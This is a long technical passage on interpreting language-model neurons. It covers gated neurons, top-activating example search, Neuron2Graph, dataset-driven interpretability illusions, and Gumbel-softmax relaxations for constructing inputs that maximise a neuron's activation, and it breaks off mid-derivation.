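# Explaining what neurons in language models respond to: token search and continuous directions

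## Neurons, tokens and directions: what has to be explained

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Most current language models are transformers, whose layers alternate between attention, which moves information from one position in the text to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. An MLP layer contains thousands of units called neurons. At every position, each neuron outputs a number, its activation, and researchers say the neuron fires where that number is far from zero. Explaining a neuron means briefly describing the inputs that make it fire and, ideally, how its firing affects the model's prediction.

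Some papers use "neuron" more broadly. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) applies it to any single dimension of any component's output, so that one layer of BERT, an early transformer, has 768 neurons and one of its attention heads has 64. The rest of this report uses the narrower sense, a hidden unit of an MLP layer, as does *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026).

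### From a sentence to a neuron

To process the sentence "She read the letter once again," a language model first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then replaces each token with its embedding, a vector looked up in a table that has one row for every token in the model's vocabulary. All the embeddings in a model have the same length, which is hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one.

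From there on, each position in the sentence has a running vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named it the residual stream. It starts as the embedding, and every layer adds something to it. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the rule for one layer is, in words:

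new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

At the position of "once", the stream begins as the embedding of "once". Attention layers add information from "read" and "letter", and MLP layers add the results of their own computations. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final vector with one stored vector per vocabulary token (the unembedding). These dot products, called logits, are scores that the model converts into probabilities for the next token. If the model predicts well, "again" gets a high probability.

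An MLP layer receives a rescaled copy of the stream at one position. Call that copy x. A neuron of the traditional kind has an input vector k and an output vector v, both fixed once training ends. It takes the dot product of k with x, passes the result through a nonlinear function f, and adds v to the stream, scaled by the outcome:

a = f(k · x), and the neuron's contribution to the stream is a v

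Here a is the activation. The simplest choice of f is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. GELU and Swish are smooth approximations of it. The layer's output is the sum of these contributions, a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … , plus a constant. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) describes this arithmetic as a memory, with the input vectors as keys and the output vectors as values. The layer usually has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

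### Gated neurons and their two poles

Most recent models use a more complicated neuron. Llama, OLMo, PaLM and Qwen all have a design called SwiGLU, and Gemma has a close relative, GEGLU. A gated neuron of this type has two input vectors, a gate vector g and a linear input vector u, and it multiplies two numbers together:

a = Swish(g · x) × (u · x), where Swish(z) = z / (1 + exp(−z))

Swish is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. In between, it dips below zero, to a minimum of about −0.28.

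A ReLU neuron can never output a negative number. A gated neuron can output large numbers of either sign. With made-up values, g · x = 3 and u · x = −2 give an activation of about −5.7, and the neuron then subtracts its output vector from the stream. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles and explain them separately, because different inputs tend to drive them. Some algebra shows why. When g · x is well above zero, Swish hardly changes it, so

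a ≈ (g · x)(u · x) = ¼ [ ((g + u) · x)² − ((g − u) · x)² ]

The activation is strongly positive when x lies along g + u and strongly negative when x lies along g − u. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) therefore counts each gated neuron as two features, one for positive activations and one for negative, each with its own input direction.

The approximation leaves out the case where both dot products are negative. The activation is then also positive, though usually small, because Swish shrinks negative numbers. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, describe a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B for which this case matters. Its output vector nearly matches the unembedding vector of "again", so a positive activation makes "again" more likely as the next token. Both of its input vectors point away from "again". Because the two input vectors are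 so similar, Gerstner and Schütze expected the dot products to agree in sign and the activation to be positive most of the time. But when they ran the model on about 20 million tokens of text, the gate was positive and the other factor negative in 67.7% of cases. In those cases the neuron made "again" less likely, often just before an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead".

The neuron's positive activations fell into two groups. Where both factors were positive, no pattern was apparent. The strongest activation was on "door" and the next strongest on the end of "volcanoes". Where both were negative, about 17% of the time, "again" was often the correct next token or a plausible one, and the neuron frequently fired on "once". A list of the largest positive activations would have included only cases from the first group.

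*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) offers evidence that the negative side of Swish is more than a by-product of smooth training. Blocking only the negative inputs to the nonlinearity in a small group of neurons damaged the model's grammar far more than doing the same to random neurons.

### Why a neuron is also a direction

The activations of all the neurons in one MLP layer at one position form a vector h. The activation of neuron 5 is the fifth entry of h, which is the projection of h onto the fifth axis, so each neuron corresponds to one direction in the space. h can also be projected onto any of the infinitely many other directions d, and this projection, d · h, is a weighted sum of many neurons' activations.

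The neuron axes of an MLP layer are special because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. Suppose a layer has two ReLU neurons with inputs (1, −1). The output is (1, 0). If we instead rotate the inputs by 45 degrees to (√2, 0), apply ReLU, and rotate back, we get (1, −1), so rotating the axes of an MLP layer changes what it computes. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that connects to it, and the model would behave exactly as before. MLP activations are therefore said to have a privileged basis, while the residual stream is not. In practice, the stream's coordinates are not quite arbitrary either, which Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tentatively attribute to the optimiser used in training.

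Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units in Llama 3.1 8B that could account for the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. Sets of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than sets of MLP output coordinates, each of which combines contributions from many neurons. This is decent evidence that the neuron axes matter to the computation, but it does not guarantee that each axis stands for something a person could name.

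### Three things called "continuous"

Work on neurons often contrasts discrete tokens with "continuous" methods, and the word covers three different objects.

- An input vector that matches no token. The embedding table has a finite number of rows, but the layers above it accept any vector of the right length. A researcher can feed in a point halfway between "letter" and "again", or a point nowhere near a word, and record what the neuron does.
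- The output vector of one neuron, the v of the formulas above. Training fixes it, and it is the same for every sentence. Studying it tells us about the neuron's effects and, by itself, little about what sets the neuron off.
- A direction spread over many neurons: a particular weighted combination of the entries of h. Somebody has to find the weights, for instance by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned directions.

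Results about one of these do not transfer to the others. For example, if the input vector that most excites a neuron resembles no word, that is a fact about the space of inputs. It does not help decide whether it would be better to explain a combination of neurons than a single neuron.

In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) call a direction "present" in a vector when the dot product of the two is well above zero. In those terms, a neuron responds to the presence of its input directions and changes how strongly its output direction is present.

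### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The superposition hypothesis explains such neurons by proposing that the network stores more concepts than it has neurons, giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. The overlap does limited harm as long as few concepts are present at once. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built small networks in which polysemantic neurons arise this way. Researchers disagree about how common polysemantic neurons are in large language models.

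A neuron can also come to respond to several unrelated inputs without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common inputs A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and splits its probability equally among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that fires on two inputs. The model has only one neuron, so no directions overlap, but an accurate description of what the neuron responds to is still "A or B".

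### What counts as success

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat any description of a component as a hypothesis, to be tested by how well it predicts the network's behaviour. A description of a neuron should predict both where it fires and where it doesn't. "Fires on English text" would cover every passage in which the "again" neuron is active, but would be wrong almost everywhere else. "Fires on the word *once*" would wrongly include "once upon a time" and miss other places where "again" is a likely continuation. A good description must also be short, because a list of every passage on which a neuron fired would match the recorded activations perfectly but would not help predict its activity on new text.

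Tigges and colleagues use stricter versions of the test, in which descriptions are used to predict whether a neuron fires in a passage, to simulate its activation token by token, and to write new text that activates it. They also report that most of a neuron's influence on the rest of the model comes from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. A description that is accurate at both extremes may therefore capture most of what the neuron does for the model, even if it is vague about the weak activations in between.

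### From pixels to tokens

One way to learn what a neuron responds to is to build an input that excites it as much as possible. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, named this activation maximisation and tried it on image networks. The problem they set was to find

x* = the input x of fixed length ρ that makes the activation h(x) largest

They fixed the image's length because otherwise they could often have raised the activation just by scaling the image up. They started from random pixels, computed the gradient (how the activation would change with a small change in each pixel), moved the image a little in that direction, rescaled it, and repeated until the activation stopped rising. On handwritten digits and small patches of natural photographs, most of nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern for a given unit. This surprised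 them, since the mathematics didn't guarantee a single peak.

The procedure changes the input in small steps, which works for images because making a pixel one per cent brighter still produces an image. Tokens are discrete, so there is nothing in the vocabulary between "once" and "again". One obvious workaround is to run the gradient steps on the embeddings instead. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) tried this on a recurrent network, an older kind of language model, in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*. The optimised vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest real word (1 would be a perfect match), and rounding such a vector to that word can lose whatever made it effective. Methods for text therefore have to search among real tokens, make the choice of token gradual, or accept an input that nobody can read.

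### The order of the job

Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a network into decomposing it into parts, describing the parts, and validating the descriptions. Someone who starts from neurons already has a decomposition, at least provisionally. They first find inputs that make each pole of a neuron fire, either by searching existing text or by constructing them. They then examine the neuron's output vector and how adding or subtracting it changes the model's predictions. A person or another model uses both results to write a description, then tests it on text that wasn't used to write it. If the description fails, either the wording is wrong or the neuron was the wrong unit to describe, and it becomes worth trying a direction spread over many neurons instead.

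## Finding inputs in existing text

The usual way to find out what makes a neuron fire is to run a large corpus of text through the model and see where the neuron is most active. The passages with the strongest activations are called the neuron's top-activating examples. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used these examples, along with automated descriptions and a readout of each neuron's effect on the output, to pick out neurons that could detect harmful text.

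### Running the search

A program feeds the corpus to the model one passage at a time and reads the activation of every neuron at every token. For each neuron, it keeps a short list of the passages with the highest activations so far and another of those with the lowest. A new passage replaces the lowest entry on the first list if its activation is higher, or the highest entry on the second if its activation is lower.

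One run over the text is enough for every neuron, because the model computes all their activations anyway. Storage is a bigger problem. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, and saving their activations at two bytes each would take about 900 gigabytes for just a million tokens. Keeping only 20 passages per pole takes about 18 million entries for the whole model, however long the corpus is.

Researchers use different sources of text. *NeuronScope* (2026) pools strongly activating passages from a million chatbot conversations and from FineWeb, a large set of web pages. Others use the model's training data. The amount of text varies even more. On the public website Neuronpedia, one page for a learned direction in Qwen3-4B draws on 16,384 passages of 128 tokens (about 2.1 million tokens in total) from a version of the Pile, a mixed collection of English text and code. Another page, for a different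 model, uses 24,576 passages of the same length from OpenWebText. Tigges and colleagues compared their neurons' activations with those in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Passage length matters because a neuron's activation can depend on text much earlier in the document. The direction in Qwen3-4B is listed with a context size of 8,192 tokens, so a 128-token passage leaves out most of the context it could have used. If a neuron's activation on the same token changes a lot when the preceding page is restored, the passages were too short.

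It also helps to show some text after the token on which the neuron fired. The model doesn't have access to that text, but the neuron may be predicting it. The essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) describes a neuron that responds to the Titanic and also seemed to have several unrelated functions. In many of the seemingly unrelated cases, the next word was "boat". The analysis tool had missed this because it used only the preceding text.

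Researchers also sample passages that activate a neuron less strongly, to see more than the extremes. They can choose these passages by percentile or by fraction of the neuron's maximum activation, and the two methods can give very different samples. Suppose two neurons both have a maximum activation of 10, but one exceeds 5 on one token in a hundred and the other on one token in a million. A sample taken just above the 99th percentile shows the first neuron firing at half strength and the second barely firing. Cammarata thinks percentiles are more common because they are easier to think about, and is wary of imposing one standard on all neurons. The weakness of using a fraction is that the maximum depends on the corpus, so one extreme passage can make many ordinary activations count as weak.

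Random sampling wastes effort if most of the passages are uninformative. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a study of neurons in image models, used importance sampling to choose which inputs to show human raters. This method picks informative inputs more often than random sampling would, then gives each one less weight in the average so that the estimate stays valid for the whole dataset. It cut the cost of labelling about 30-fold.

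Gated neurons need separate text samples for their positive and negative activations. Ranking passages by absolute activation can mix two unrelated sets and make the neuron's responses look less consistent than they are.

### Which tokens in a passage matter

A top-activating passage may contain a hundred tokens of which three are relevant. In a model that reads from left to right, nothing after the firing token can have influenced it. To narrow things down further, researchers delete or mask the earlier tokens one at a time and measure the activation again. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *N2G*, defined the importance of token k as

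I = 1 − (activation with token k masked) / (original activation)

If masking a token takes the activation from 8 to 2, the token's importance is 0.75. If the activation doesn't change, the importance is 0. A negative importance means the token was suppressing the activation. On a gated neuron, importance can also exceed 1. If masking a token takes the activation from 4 to −2, its importance is 1.5, which means the token determined which pole fired.

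Masking one token at a time can miss tokens that matter when any one of them is enough to activate the neuron. For example, a neuron might fire on "prescribed" if either "doctor" or "clinic" came earlier. In a passage with both words, masking either one leaves the other in place, so both get an importance of 0. Masking them together reveals the dependence. If no single token in a passage seems to matter but the activation collapses when the whole context is removed, the passage may contain redundant tokens like these.

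Substitution replaces a token with a different word. Deleting "doctor" can show that the word matters, but substitution is needed to test whether "nurse" or "plumber" would activate the neuron as strongly. Substitution also helps separate features that always occur together in the corpus. If every top-activating passage starts a sentence with "doctor", changing the word or moving it shows whether the neuron responds to the word or its position.

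These experiments need more computation per neuron than the original search, because each neuron has its own passages. Masking 30 tokens in each of 20 passages takes 600 more runs of the model.

### Neuron2Graph

In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) combined these steps in an automatic procedure called Neuron2Graph. They applied it to a small transformer with six MLP layers of 3,072 neurons each. They chose this model because its neurons tend to be easier to interpret. Its activation function, SoLU, discourages many neurons in a layer from firing at once. For each neuron, they started with the 20 passages from the training data that activate it most, each 1,024 tokens long, which they took from a public collection called Neuroscope.

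1. Pruning. The program finds the token with the highest activation in the passage, called the pivot. Starting from the pivot alone, it adds back the preceding tokens from right to left until the activation is at least half of what it was in the full passage.
2. Importance. It masks each remaining token in turn and applies the formula above.
3. Substitution. For each important token, a second language model, DistilBERT, proposes other words that would be likely in the same place. The program runs these variants through the original model and keeps those on which the neuron still fires at least half as strongly.
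4. Building the graph. The program arranges the results as a tree that starts from the firing token and works backwards through the context. Unimportant tokens become wildcards, which match anything. Each complete path stores an activation, as a fraction of the neuron's maximum.

One neuron in layer 1, for example, fired on "except" after words such as "everyone". Its graph has "except" at the first level and the words that can precede it at the next. To predict the neuron's activation on new text, the program looks up each token in the graph's first level and checks whether the text before it matches a path. If nothing matches, it predicts zero.

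The graphs made it easy to see how a neuron's triggers were organised. One neuron had separate graphs for a Dutch phrase, a Swedish phrase and variations on the English phrase "a fun, over the top". A neuron in layer 4 needed "category: reptiles" near the firing token and also responded to "idae", the ending of many scientific names for animal families, at varying distances before that token. As Foote and colleagues restored the context, the activation jumped with each additional "idae".

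To test the graphs, they built each one from ten of the neuron's 20 passages and used it to predict where the neuron would fire in the other ten. A neuron counted as firing when its activation exceeded half of its maximum. Precision is the share of predicted firings that were real, and recall is the share of real firings that the graph predicted. They compared the graphs with two simple lookup tables. One recorded each token's highest activation and ignored context, and the other also required the five preceding tokens to match exactly.

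| Layer | Graph: precision | Graph: recall | Token table: precision | Token table: recall | Five-token context: precision | Five-token context: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
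| 5 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.26 |

The graphs struck a better balance than either table in every layer, but they got worse in later layers. In the last layer, more than half of the firings they predicted were false alarms on average. Foote and colleagues attribute this to later neurons responding to more abstract ideas, which many different words can express. Ten passages don't contain enough of those words, and a graph that matches exact tokens can't generalise to the rest. One neuron they found fires on almost any token that is part of a repeated sequence, a pattern that can be described in a sentence but not captured by a list of tokens.

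The test was also fairly easy, because all the passages came from the neuron's top 20. Foote and colleagues acknowledged that the scores therefore don't cover weaker activations. Building graphs for the whole model took about 48 hours on one modest GPU, or nine seconds per neuron. In most later work, a language model reads the examples and writes a description instead of building a graph, but the quality of the examples matters just as much.

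### One unit, four datasets

Two years earlier, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) had shown in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that a convincing set of top-activating examples can be badly misleading. BERT places a special marker at the start of every input, and its final layer represents that marker with a vector of 768 numbers, which people often use as a summary of the sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied the components of this vector rather than MLP neurons, so each unit gave one number per sentence.

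In "An Interpretability Illusion for BERT", researchers ran sentences from four datasets through BERT: Quora questions, a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, Wikipedia itself, and a collection of books. For each dataset, annotators read the sentences that most activated a unit and labelled any pattern the sentences shared. A unit often seemed to represent a single, simple concept within one dataset, but its top sentences in another dataset had a different pattern. On average, annotators found about 2.5 distinct patterns per unit.

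Directions have the same problem as single units. The top sentences along linear combinations of units, including random combinations, also had patterns that looked meaningful and changed with the dataset. Because even a random direction can produce such a pattern, finding one is weak evidence that the model uses the unit.

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion to three causes: the datasets, the geometry of BERT's vectors, and the annotators. Each dataset covers a narrow slice of possible English sentences, and its vectors form a cloud in which sentences with similar meanings are close together. The top sentences in any direction come from one edge of the cloud. They tend to be neighbours, so they look alike whether or not the direction means anything. A second dataset forms a different cloud, with different sentences at its edge. The annotators contributed because people can see patterns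 that aren't there.

Bolukbasi and colleagues studied a vector from the residual stream, which lacks the privileged basis of an MLP layer, so their result doesn't establish that MLP neurons are equally misleading. The argument about narrow datasets still applies to MLP neurons, though, and the finding influenced the field's view of neurons in general. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list it among the reasons researchers moved away from neurons.

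Researchers can catch this illusion by collecting top-activating examples from several very different corpora and labelling them separately, without knowing which corpus or unit they came from. If the labels disagree, the description must cover all of them or be limited to a stated kind of text. Including examples from random directions shows how often annotators find a pattern by chance. A randomly initialised network is another useful control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects cases in which several popular methods gave plausible explanations of networks that had never been trained.

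### What a corpus leaves out

Some inputs that excite a neuron are too rare to appear in a sample of text. If one occurs once in every 10 million tokens, there is about an 81% chance that a sample of 2.1 million tokens, like the one behind the Qwen3-4B page, won't contain it. In 10 billion tokens it should occur about a thousand times, but it still won't be among the top 20 examples if more common inputs excite the neuron more strongly. Tigges and colleagues give the example of a neuron for Colorado with a rare "Tornado mode".

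Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how much data such cases require. Their experiments are on image models, but the mathematics is general. In one simulation, one input in a thousand contains a given concept. The neuron fires on 90% of those inputs and on 5% of all inputs, so the concept accounts for only 1.8% of its firings. Someone who looks at 20 randomly chosen firings has about a 70% chance of never seeing the concept.

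Measuring how well the neuron detects the concept is also harder when the concept is rare. A standard measure is AUROC, the probability that the neuron is more active on a random input with the concept than on a random input without it. With probability 1 − δ, the error in this measure is at most

r = √( ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n) )

where n is the number of inputs and ρ is the share of them that contain the concept. For a 95% guarantee that the error is no more than 0.05, one needs about 15,500 inputs if the concept is in 5% of them, and about 740,000 if it is in 0.1%. Choosing the best of 1,000 candidate concepts, rather than testing one fixed in advance, nearly triples both numbers. The bound assumes random sampling, so a list of top-activating passages doesn't qualify.

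If a description misses a trigger, running more text through the model can reveal strong activations that the description doesn't cover. A targeted corpus is often more efficient. A few thousand weather reports are more likely to reveal the tornado case than another million random web pages. Yan and colleagues also propose resampling the dataset many times and repeating the whole procedure. If the winning concept keeps changing, the data can't support a single answer. But resampling only reuses existing text, so resampling Wikipedia can't show how a neuron responds to Quora questions.

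Other inputs are missing from the corpus because they combine features that never occur together there. A neuron might respond weakly to legal language and to recipes, but strongly to a recipe written as a contract. The corpus may contain many examples of each but none of the combination. Neuron2Graph's substitutions would be unlikely to find it, because DistilBERT proposes words that fit the existing context. One sign of a missing combination is that a constructed text activates the neuron more than anything in the corpus does. Tigges and colleagues constructed such text even when the corpus had 10 billion tokens. A simple check is to splice together pieces of different top-activating passages and see whether the activation rises.

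A list of a neuron's most extreme activations leaves out the middle of the range, even though the corpus contains it. The list can't even cover the top and bottom 3% of activations, which carry most of the neuron's influence. For a neuron that runs at every token, 3% of 10 billion tokens is 300 million positions at each end. At weaker activations, the subject often broadens. Cammarata reports that a neuron for Donald Trump also fires weakly on MAGA hats and on people connected to him, and that the Titanic neuron fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. Whether these count as the same job depends on how broadly one defines a job, and Cammarata says that the estimated share of neurons with one main job changes with that definition.

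A description of a neuron is too narrow if it fits the passages that activate the neuron most but not those that activate it less. To check for this, one can draw passages at random from several ranges of activation and count how many in each range fit the description. The samples need to be reasonably large, because even if all 20 passages from a range fit, up to 14% of the passages in that range could still be exceptions, at 95% confidence. It also helps to include passages that match the description but leave the neuron inactive, to catch a description that is too broad.

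### Does the choice of text decide how interpretable a model looks?

Tigges and colleagues, who work at the interpretability company Goodfire, and Cammarata both argue that neurons are easier to understand than most researchers had thought. In a LessWrong post, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replied that this depends on the text, and asked which prompts and documents Goodfire had used. The post argues that interpretability is worth having mainly because models behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar situations, so explanations should make good predictions there too. It suggests trying five kinds of text: made-up patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, "glitch" tokens that set off strange behaviour, system prompts and similar documents that get special emphasis in training, and jailbreaks and other malicious prompts. It reports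 no experiments of its own.

Some evidence supports the general claim. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that the choice of text can change what a unit appears to mean, although they studied an older model and a different kind of unit. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) provides more direct evidence from mixture-of-experts models. These models divide the neurons of an MLP layer into groups called experts, and a component called the router sends each token to only a few experts. Tigges and colleagues studied a model of this kind, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

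Neurons inside experts looked unusually selective only when inneratom-ai measured them on the tokens that the router had sent them. Their strongest activations then fell on few distinct tokens. If an expert receives mostly numbers, its neurons' top examples will mostly be numbers, however the neurons would respond to other input. To test whether this sorting explained the selectivity, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, instead of the router. In two models the neurons looked almost as selective with these groups, so much of the apparent selectivity came from the sorting. The result may not hold for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which the test did not include, because its choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

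The descriptions that Tigges and colleagues produced do work beyond the passages they came from. Given a description, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and the descriptions also helped to write the new texts that beat the corpus. These results are hard to explain if the descriptions only reflect quirks of one sample, but neither test is conclusive. The 95% figure comes from distinguishing activating passages from random text, which is much easier than distinguishing them from near misses. And a text written to match a description can't reveal a trigger that the description leaves out.

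So the text clearly affects how interpretable a neuron looks, but the evidence doesn't show that it is the deciding factor. To test this directly, one could write a fixed set of descriptions from ordinary web text, run the model on each of the five kinds of text that testingthewaters lists, and measure the share of strong activations that the descriptions predict. If the share is about the same as on fresh web text, the choice of corpus matters less than the post suggests. If it drops sharply on jailbreaks, for example, the descriptions would be least reliable on text where a safety researcher might most want to use them.

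## Relaxing the choice of token so that gradients can be used

Researchers would like to construct inputs for a neuron by following the gradient, as Erhan and colleagues did with images. This requires changing the input in small steps, which isn't possible with tokens because the model receives each one as a row number in the embedding table, and moving from row 4,312 to row 4,313 might replace "letter" with "volcano".

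A token can be written as a one-hot vector x, a list with a 1 for that token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Its embedding is then the product xM, where M is the embedding table. This product is also defined when x is not one-hot, so we can calculate how the activation would change if x put a little weight on a different token. A relaxation allows such in-between inputs during the search and converts the result back into real tokens at the end.

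### Four ways to relax the choice

Poerner and colleagues compared four relaxations. In the formulas below, f is the target neuron's activation. Each formula covers one token position, although the search normally changes several at once.

Embedding optimisation ignores the vocabulary until the last step:

find the vector e that maximises f(e), then take the word whose embedding is nearest to e

Nothing keeps e close to a word's embedding, so the average cosine similarity in Poerner and colleagues' experiment was only 0.24, an angle of about 76 degrees.

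One can instead optimise the token weights:

find the x that maximises f(xM), then take the token with the largest weight

Allowing any weighted sum of token embeddings does little to keep the result close to real tokens. The weights can become very large or negative, so the result might be 40 times "horse" minus 35 times "cow", which is unlike anything the model saw in training. A vocabulary also usually has many more tokens than an embedding has dimensions, so weighted sums can produce practically any vector. Keeping only the token with the largest weight then discards most of the sum.

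A softmax rules out such weights by making them all positive and making them add up to 1:

find the x that maximises f(pM), where pᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + …)

The input is now a weighted average of real embeddings. But the best average may be spread over many tokens, and it can excite a neuron that none of those tokens excites alone. Take a made-up gated neuron that reads two-dimensional embeddings directly. Its gate responds to the first coordinate and its linear input to the second. If "doctor" is (1, 0) and "boat" is (0, 1), the activations are

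- "doctor": Swish(1) × 0 = 0
- "boat": Swish(0) × 1 = 0
- half of each: Swish(0.5) × 0.5 ≈ 0.16

Rounding the mixture to either of its two tokens loses the 0.16, because the activation is a nonlinear function of the input. If it were linear, an average of tokens could never give a higher activation than the best of them.

The Gumbel-softmax adds random noise to the log-probabilities and divides by a temperature τ:

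p̃ᵢ = softmax( (log pᵢ + gᵢ) / τ ), where gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ) and each uᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1

The search maximises f(p̃M), drawing new noise at each step and gradually lowering the temperature τ. As τ falls, the input changes from a smooth mixture of tokens to nearly a single token.

### A worked example

Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the noise values gᵢ are 0.1, 1.2 and 0.3. The formula amounts to multiplying each probability by exp(gᵢ), raising the result to the power 1/τ, and rescaling so that the weights add up to 1.

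| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Noise | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Probability × exp(noise) | 0.663 | 0.996 | 0.135 |
| Weight at τ = 1 | 0.370 | 0.555 | 0.075 |
| Weight at τ = 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.983 | 0.000 |

Lowering the temperature turned a mixture into something very close to token B. Without the noise, token A would have a weight of 0.999 at τ = 0.1 on every step with these probabilities. With the noise, each token's chance of having the largest weight equals its probability, so B has the largest weight in 30% of draws. The search therefore keeps trying the less likely tokens, and late in the run it measures the activation on inputs that closely resemble real ones. This is the advantage over the plain softmax, which can settle on a smooth mixture.

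### A small model trained on captions

Poerner and colleagues tested all four relaxations on Imaginet, a pair of recurrent networks that share one table of word embeddings. One predicts the next word of a caption, and the other predicts visual features of the scene the caption describes. Both learned from 566,435 captions in MSCOCO, a collection of captioned photographs.

Poerner and colleagues tested 160 randomly chosen units in the output layers, which they call neurons although they are not hidden units. In the language model, each unit's activation is the score of a possible next word, so the "race" neuron gives the score for "race". For each unit, they optimised a five-word input, converted it to real words, and compared the unit's activation on those words with its activation on the five-word sequence in the corpus that activated it most.

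Embedding optimisation, unrestricted weights and the plain softmax did worse than corpus search, while the Gumbel-softmax did consistently better (p < 0.001 in both networks). The Gumbel-softmax also did better on hidden units, which Poerner and colleagues tested in groups because a single unit was too easy to drive to its maximum value.

| Target | Best words in the corpus | Activation | Words from the Gumbel-softmax | Activation |
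|---|---|---|---|---|
| A visual feature | pizza a sandwich and appetizers | 48.44 | fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas | 64.46 |
| Score for "umbrella" | a woman sitting under an | 13.28 | campbell lawn raincoat under an | 17.54 |
| Score for "race" | finish line at a horse | 9.45 | horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they | 13.32 |

(The misspellings come from the model's own vocabulary.)

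The optimised inputs corrected two impressions from the corpus. The corpus's best sequences for the visual network contain words such as "a" and "and" only because English captions do. The optimised inputs rarely include these words, which suggests that the visual network ignores them. In the language model, the search sometimes kept "under an" directly before the place where "umbrella" would go, so grammar seems to matter there.

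The corpus example for "race" is only about horses, whereas the constructed one also includes motorbikes. Poerner and colleagues concluded that the unit responds to both. That is plausible, but they compared only one constructed input with one corpus input, and motorbikes might well have appeared further down a list of the top 20 corpus examples. To check that the unit responds to motorbikes, one could replace "motocycles" with a neutral word and see whether the activation falls.

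A good search can be expected to beat a corpus of captions on activation alone, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ five-word sequences, nearly all of them gibberish that no caption would contain. It is more informative that three of the four relaxations failed to beat the captions.

### What went wrong with BERT

In *What does BERT dream of?*, Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) applied the same technique to BERT, a transformer. They started each run from one of the ten corpus sentences that most activated the target neuron, and let the search change anything from a single word to the whole sentence. They kept the special markers at the beginning and end of the input fixed, because the method failed completely when those could change too.

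The results were unpredictable, and poor for a method that started from a top corpus sentence. In one successful run, the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570. For other neurons, the search couldn't even get back to the starting sentence's activation. Changing one word worked more often than changing a whole sentence, but still failed in some cases.

To find out why, Bäuerle and Wexler simplified the problem to one word and tried every word in the vocabulary in that position. For one neuron, the best word was "hands", but it had a very low weight during the search. The search discarded "hands" while it was still working with mixtures and couldn't recover it later. By the end, the only candidates left were the word pieces "pile", "gas" and "gles", none of which activated the neuron strongly.

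The mathematics of the softmax helps explain this. Leaving out the noise, the gradient of the activation with respect to token j's entry in x is

pⱼ (sⱼ − s̄) / τ

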